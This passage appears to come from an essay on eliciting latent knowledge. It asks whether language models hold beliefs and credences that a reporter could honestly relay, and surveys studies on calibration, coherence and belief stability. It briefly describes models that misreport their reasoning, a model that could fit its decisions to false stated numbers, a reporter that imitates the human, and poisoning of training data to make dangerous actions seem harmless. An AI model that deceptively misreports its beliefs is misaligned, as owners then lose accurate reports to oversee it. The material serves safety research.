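Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules of thumb. Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why such rules can be enough. Networks they trained to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often made errors, but the legal next moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. The original task had been to predict legal moves, so an error that didn't affect those moves didn't reduce accuracy on that task.

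The SmartVault's predictor could likewise have a wrong picture of the room wherever the mistakes don't spoil the video.

In the taxi case, behaviour alone couldn't distinguish a bad map from a good map badly used, which is a reason for caution about the planets. The network might represent masses and distances but fail to use them in a new task. It might also have no view about forces. Kepler predicted orbits from their shapes without Newton's law, and someone who knows only the shapes has no answer about the force, rather than a wrong one. If the network is in that position, the five strange laws came from the extra training, and it never believed any of them. Training a reporter on a few labelled answers could likewise create a view that the predictor didn't have.

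### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, so people can check more directly whether a right answer rests on bad grounds. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of reasoning by three models. Between 50 and 69 percent of the correct answers, depending on the model, came with reasoning that scored below the study's threshold for soundness. The share was highest, at 68 percent on average, for questions that required combining facts from several sources. These models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

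*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies such failures. In one example, a model works out the wrong rule for who wins a game, but the rule happens to give the right count for the range of numbers in the question. In another, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get −827, and then gives the correct answer, 73, on the next line.

Such errors are easy to miss. *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, includes automatic checks on the arithmetic and the individual steps. Together, these checks found only 36 percent of the flawed steps that human experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

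The game example looks much like a Gettier case, where a justified belief is true only by luck. The model reached a true conclusion through a falsehood, and the conclusion would have been wrong if the range of numbers had been slightly larger. But in Gettier's own cases, the person reasons well from good evidence that happens to be misleading. If the model derived its rule through poor reasoning, its belief was not justified, and its right answer is closer to a lucky guess.

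A model is very unlikely to reach the answer of 73 by chance after getting −827, so something other than the written steps probably produced it. The model may have remembered the problem or solved it in its internal computation. It might then know the answer but give a wrong account of how it got there. A reporter would be right to pass on the answer but should not present the written steps as the model's reasons.

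The planetary orbit example is even less like a Gettier case, because a network that predicts positions correctly in one new solar system after another isn't lucky. People who believed that the sun circled the earth knew when it would rise the next day, although their explanation was false. By the same standard, the network may know where a planet will be without knowing why. The reporter's owner can rely on such a model for the kinds of questions it trained on, but should be much more careful with questions about causes.

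### Using an honest false report

An honest report that is false still tells the owner what the system takes to be true. One use is to set it against other evidence. Suppose the reporter gives a 97 percent chance that the diamond is there, and the owner then uses a gem tester that flags 99 percent of fakes and 1 percent of real diamonds. It flags the stone. If the tester's errors are independent of the predictor's, the probability that the stone is a fake is

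(0.03 × 0.99) / (0.03 × 0.99 + 0.97 × 0.01) ≈ 0.75

So one good test is enough to outweigh a confident mistake. If the owner also has good reason to think the reporter is honest, they can conclude that the predictor is at fault.

Knowing a system's mistaken picture of the world also helps us predict what it will do. Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi network's activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection. After the edit, the network's next turn was correct for the false location in 93 percent of 200 test scenes. Without the edit, it never made that turn. Someone who knew only the taxi's true position would have predicted the wrong turn. Similarly, an owner who hears that the cold makes the scale read low can predict that the system will ignore a light copy on the next cold night. A reporter that silently corrected the predictor's mistake would hide the information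 needed to predict this.

Such predictions depend on the model acting on what it reports, and models don't always do so. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about subjects such as factory farming. Their answers to closely related questions changed, but their behaviour in practical tasks did not. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, implanted specific facts and found that models used them in practical tasks. A model's report about a specific fact may therefore predict its behaviour better than its report about a general outlook.

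The owner can also try to correct the model. In the experiments with implanted facts, arguing with the model did little, but its belief in the implanted fact fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. However, for most kinds of fact, a search result supporting the falsehood moved the original model about as far toward the falsehood. The model was responding to whatever looked authoritative, so anyone who can show it documents can also mislead it.

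A correction made by further training lasts longer but can affect other beliefs. In the forum post's experiments, the larger model's probe gave true statements an average probability 0.88 higher than false ones. After training on one false fact, this gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes the drop to the falsehood, but training on a set of mathematical problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so training on a narrow range of documents may be partly responsible. Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on a single invented fact made it worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones. An owner who corrects one belief this way should test the others again.

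All three uses require someone to suspect the mistake or have evidence from elsewhere. If the predictor has missed a danger that the owner doesn't know about either, an honest reporter will answer that the plan is safe, as the Alignment Research Center accepts. Neither better honesty training nor a perfect probe can change that answer, because the predictor contains no warning of the danger.

Cross-examination is also a weak defence, because a mistaken model can be entirely consistent, whereas a liar may contradict itself when the owner asks about related matters. The models that believed in hotter ovens also planned kitchens around them, and when an opponent pointed out contradictions, they usually explained them away. Someone could exploit this by planting documents in a model's training data that describe a dangerous action as harmless. To catch a danger that the predictor misses, the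 owner needs checks that don't rely on the predictor, such as a guard testing the stone, and limits on what the vault's AI may do until those checks are done.

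## Whether present models have beliefs and credences to report

A reporter can pass on a model's best guess or credence only if the model has one. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, and some critics conclude that they can't believe anything, because predicting text is all they do.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, and people still came to track the truth about many things because it was useful. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does.

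### Four standards for a belief

Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them under a proper scoring rule. These methods may not work on a model, which can't spend money and may not want it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a network, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs there. They set four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

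Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well, and false beliefs rarely would. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and believed by most Westerners, so a probe may pick up any of these. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested a published truth probe after adding negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

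Coherence means beliefs fit together. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change how strongly the model believes it. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. Nobody can count the stars in the Milky Way, but the number is either even or odd, so a model's credences in the two should add up to 1. But the opinions of most Westerners may be fairly coherent too, so coherence doesn't show that a view is the model's own.

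Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects. ELK depends on this because it has to read beliefs on subjects where nobody can supply labels. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the internal direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then edit its internal state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model recommends a newspaper instead. The change is evidence that the model relied on that state when giving its advice.

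### Other people's beliefs inside the predictor

A good predictor also benefits from representing beliefs it doesn't hold. To forecast a robbery, the SmartVault's predictor may represent what the thief and the guard each think is happening. It may also represent possibilities it has ruled out. A reporter looking for the state that means "the diamond is on its pedestal" could find several candidates, which will mostly agree in easy cases.

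Unlike a human simulator, a reporter that picks the guard's view correctly translates a state in the predictor. Forcing the reporter to read the predictor's internal state would therefore not prevent the mistake.

Suppose a thief fools the guard but not the predictor, so that the guard's view now differs from the predictor's own. Both views were accurate throughout training, both are coherent, and both affect the forecast, but they affect different parts of it. Editing the guard's view should change whether the guard raises the alarm in the predicted video, while editing the predictor's own view should change what people find when they open the glass case. Herrmann and Levinstein require a model to use a belief in a role appropriate for belief, so a lot depends on which role counts as appropriate. They admit that there are no comprehensive tests for this, because nobody has a good overview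 of how a model turns its beliefs into text.

The predictor's view may also be spread over several specialised parts that sometimes conflict. A reporter could learn to read the part that is usually right, and report the wrong view when the others override it. Other beliefs may not be stored anywhere, but only follow from what the predictor represents. The reporter then has to infer these beliefs itself, without adding conclusions that the predictor would reject.

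### Doubts about credences

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute degrees of confidence to models generally mean it literally, and that these attributions may be generally false. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive.

The best argument that models have credences is that credences would explain what models can do. A model that navigates a simulated space by text commands and then describes the space seems to have some degree of confidence about where things are, but it may instead have learned patterns in language that are enough to choose the next word. Probes that separate true from false sentences show that a model contains information about truth, but Keeling and Street point out that a probe would do equally well if the model had desires that happened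 to be stronger for true statements. A state that only marks sentences as true or false is also not a degree of belief.

They also doubt the three usual ways of measuring credences. The simplest is to ask the model for a number, but the model draws its answer at random from a range of possible ones, so a model that replied 75 percent could easily have replied 60.

Researchers can instead ask many times and count the answers, as Eikema and colleagues did. The count then depends on the temperature T, a setting chosen by the user. If the network gives token k a score of x_k, the probability of that token is

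p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

If two possible answers have scores that differ by 1, the higher-scoring one appears 73 percent of the time at temperature T = 1, 88 percent at T = 0.5 and 62 percent at T = 2. Keeling and Street grant that T = 1, the usual value in training, is a natural choice, but they see no explanation of why the frequency at that temperature should match a credence.

The third method reads off the probability of the word "Yes". But "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim, and adding their probabilities still leaves out "probably" and "unsure". There is no obvious way to combine a 70 percent probability of "Yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes these probabilities.

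These are good reasons not to equate a credence with any single output. They are weaker objections to treating outputs as imperfect evidence of a credence, provided that separately obtained outputs indicate the same credence.

### Whether the numbers explain the choices

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for a probability and a decision about the same patient in separate conversations. If the model acts on the probability it states, its decision should give no further clue about the patient's condition:

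Pr(ill | stated probability, decision) = Pr(ill | stated probability)

Its decisions should also shift steadily towards those that better suit a sick patient as the stated probability of illness rises. Both conditions hold for a wide range of roughly rational agents, whatever their goals.

The SmartVault shows what a failure of the equation would mean. Suppose the system gives theft a probability of 0.3 on each of 100 nights, and thefts occur on 30 of them, so the number is perfectly calibrated. But the system also marks 40 of the nights for a check the next day, and 24 of the thefts fall on those nights. Thefts occur on 60 percent of the marked nights and 10 percent of the others, so the system had information that its stated 0.3 left out. We can detect this without looking inside the model, though someone has to find out which nights had thefts.

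Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times, and the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict test of the equation. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 15 percent for Llama and by 5 or 6 percent for the others, but the uncertainty range includes zero for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not repair the failures, as one would expect if the probabilities were missing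 information.

Decisions clearly tracked the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations. In another 6, the data were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and only Llama on fever violated it. The researchers also told the models that a proper scoring rule would grade their probabilities. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers about as much as asking again did, but changed Llama's much more.

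Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some roughly rational agent who held the stated belief would produce the same data. Such tests can't establish more than that. A model could pass while deliberately misreporting if it were sophisticated enough to fit its decisions to its false numbers.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden number that every answer reflects imperfectly. For each case, they gave a model 16 different prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, usually with stated stakes. For example, the model might be told that it should act if the probability is above 20 percent, that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet pays 4 to 1. These are all the same rule for anyone who cares only about the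 average result.

The researchers then looked for a single number z, between 0 and 1, that would account for all 16 answers to a case. For each decision they assumed

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(x) is the log-odds of x, and α and β can differ between questions. A higher z therefore always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's answers had no common source of this sort, some of them would be little help in predicting the rest.

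The study used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For highly capable models, a hidden number z inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions well, and a z inferred from the decisions predicted the probability answers well. The predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were much less accurate for weak models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

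For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured as improvement over guessing. For instance, if guessing ordered 50 percent of cases correctly, the other answers 90 percent, and the stated probability alone 87 percent, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 92 percent. Weak models had less coherent beliefs, and their stated probabilities summarized those beliefs much less accurately.

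Wording also affected weaker models, which often acted only at a higher probability when the action was described as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. It need not be a fault in the weaker models' beliefs, since a cautious person may also avoid bets. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how beliefs lead to decisions, cites evidence that models tend to use their own preferences even when a user specifies different ones.

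Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the model or to one run of it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without settling on a number, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. One run may arrive at 0.45 and another at 0.60, so that their best guesses are opposite. The vault's owner should question the run that chose the plan, because a new run may have a different view.

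None of this shows what inside a model makes its answers agree. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* comes closer. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished Gemma 3 27B's more confident answers from its less confident ones, and strengthened or weakened it while the model answered 500 questions. Strengthening it made the model abstain less often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer. But the pattern may partly represent an inclination to abstain, because the researchers identified confident answers by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining.

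The same work bears on the doubt about asking a model for a number. In all four models studied, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after controlling for the probabilities of the answer tokens, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's stated confidence can therefore help us predict what the model will do and still be a mediocre guide to whether it is right.

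### Coherence and stability

A model can act on its probabilities even if they are inconsistent with each other. Suppose it gives theft a probability of 0.5 on foggy nights and 0.1 on clear ones, and fog a probability of 0.25. Its overall probability of theft should be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. Yamin and colleagues checked whether models' probabilities about patients satisfied the same relation, and usually found much larger errors than those of a simple statistical model trained on the real data. Models that did well on decisions did not necessarily do well on this check.

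*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities elicited in separate conversations frequently break basic rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of the alternatives may not add up to 1, or the same event may get a different probability when it is described differently. Within a single dialogue, stronger models are mostly coherent. But a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.7 can get 0.3 for the opposite by subtraction, so coherence across conversations would be better evidence of a settled view. When they answered without reasoning, the models also failed to update their probabilities accurately on new evidence.

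A model's view can also change while its answers stay consistent. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses Twenty Questions, in which the model must secretly choose a target and keep to it. If the answers so far fit both a cat and a dog, the model can switch from one to the other without contradicting itself. The researchers therefore track the model's distribution over possible targets from turn to turn, as well as its answers.

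In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) adapt Leitgeb's idea of stable belief. A model may support "Oslo is in Norway" and "Paris is in France" equally, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. To measure a belief's stability, they consider the other statements the model doesn't reject. Stability is the share of these statements that leave the model's support for the belief above a threshold when the model takes them as given. They estimate this with probes on 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, using sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is the belief and x is the other statement.

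Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of drugs. The probability of a belief explained less than half of the variation in its stability. No more than 0.21 percent of pairs of statements were exactly coherent, but making a pair coherent typically took an adjustment of only 1.5 percentage points for cities and 5 or 6 for the other subjects.

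The researchers tested whether stability affects behaviour by matching beliefs of similar probability and having a simulated user challenge the model three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effects were small, and in 24 of the 36 the confidence interval included zero. Many of the "given" statements concern unrelated cities or drugs and should make no difference, so some of the measured instability may come from how the probe handles an odd sentence.

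### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models understand this, using 200 such sentences spoken by a character called Robin.

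The models generally found the sentences less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance of the sentences rose by 53 percentage points if the models reasoned first and by 40 if they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the corresponding rises were only 6 and 15 points.

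The researchers then asked the models separately what Robin would say in a given situation and which situation could have led her to say a given sentence. In one situation, engineers have shown that a glass walkway is safe but Robin believes it isn't. Nearly all the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, which fits the rule that people assert only what they believe. Yet when given the sentence "It is safe, but I don't believe that", many of them picked this same situation as a likely source. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore in their written reasoning in over 89 percent of cases, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

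All these questions concern Robin, so the results don't show whether the models have beliefs of their own. They do show that a model can state the rule linking assertion to belief without consistently reasoning from it, so a reporter may explain honesty well without being honest.

### What each target needs

A best guess requires the least. For a yes-or-no question, the same answer only has to stay more probable however we ask. Errors of a few percentage points reverse the guess only when the credence is near one half. However, Smolin and Wilder's main score only measures whether cases are in the right order. If a model's stated risks were all 20 percentage points lower than those it acted on, the patients would stay in order, but one with a risk of 0.6 would be reported as probably healthy. Their comparison of stated stakes with actual decisions helps, because the strongest model acted close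 to the thresholds it was given. The evidence that strong models have a reportable best guess on questions like these is fairly good, as long as we put the question to a single run.

To count as credences, a model's stated probabilities must be consistent with one another, and the results on this are mixed. A single stated probability can summarise a strong model's decisions about a case, but an owner who combines answers from different conversations needs those answers to obey the rules of probability together. If ten stated risks of 2 percent are each 1.5 points too low, they add up to 20 percent instead of 35.

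Knowledge also requires reliability, which agreement and stability don't measure. A model that was wrong about every werewolf could still answer all 16 prompts consistently. Dies and colleagues note that a false belief which resists all counterevidence would be highly stable, and models with implanted false facts come close to having such beliefs.

### Behaviour with another cause

Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that models believe anything. Philosophers called interpretationists would answer that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by attributing them to it. Keeling and Street require more, because they take a credence to be a mental state that helps to cause behaviour. A spreadsheet that computed one risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, and derived 16 answers from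 it, would do very well on Smolin and Wilder's test.

Each kind of evidence allows some explanation other than a belief of the model's own:

| Result | What it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities and decisions agree | One number summarises the model's answers | The model imitates a consistent person |
| Probabilities cohere within a conversation | The model respects the rules of probability | It adjusts each answer to fit the last |
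| An answer survives pressure | The model has a settled view | Training has made it reluctant to back down |
| A probe separates true from false | The model contains information about truth | The probe reads what most people believe |
| Editing an internal state changes decisions | The model uses that state | The edit changes its inclination to act |

Imitation is the most serious of these for ELK. Suppose all of the system's answers in the memory-reading example came from a simulation of the human. It would state the human's 0.97 instead of the predictor's 0.3, decline an inspection and accept a bet on the diamond at generous odds. Its words and choices would agree, so behavioural tests would indicate a coherent belief. To discover the 0.3, someone would have to look at what the predictor uses to forecast the video.
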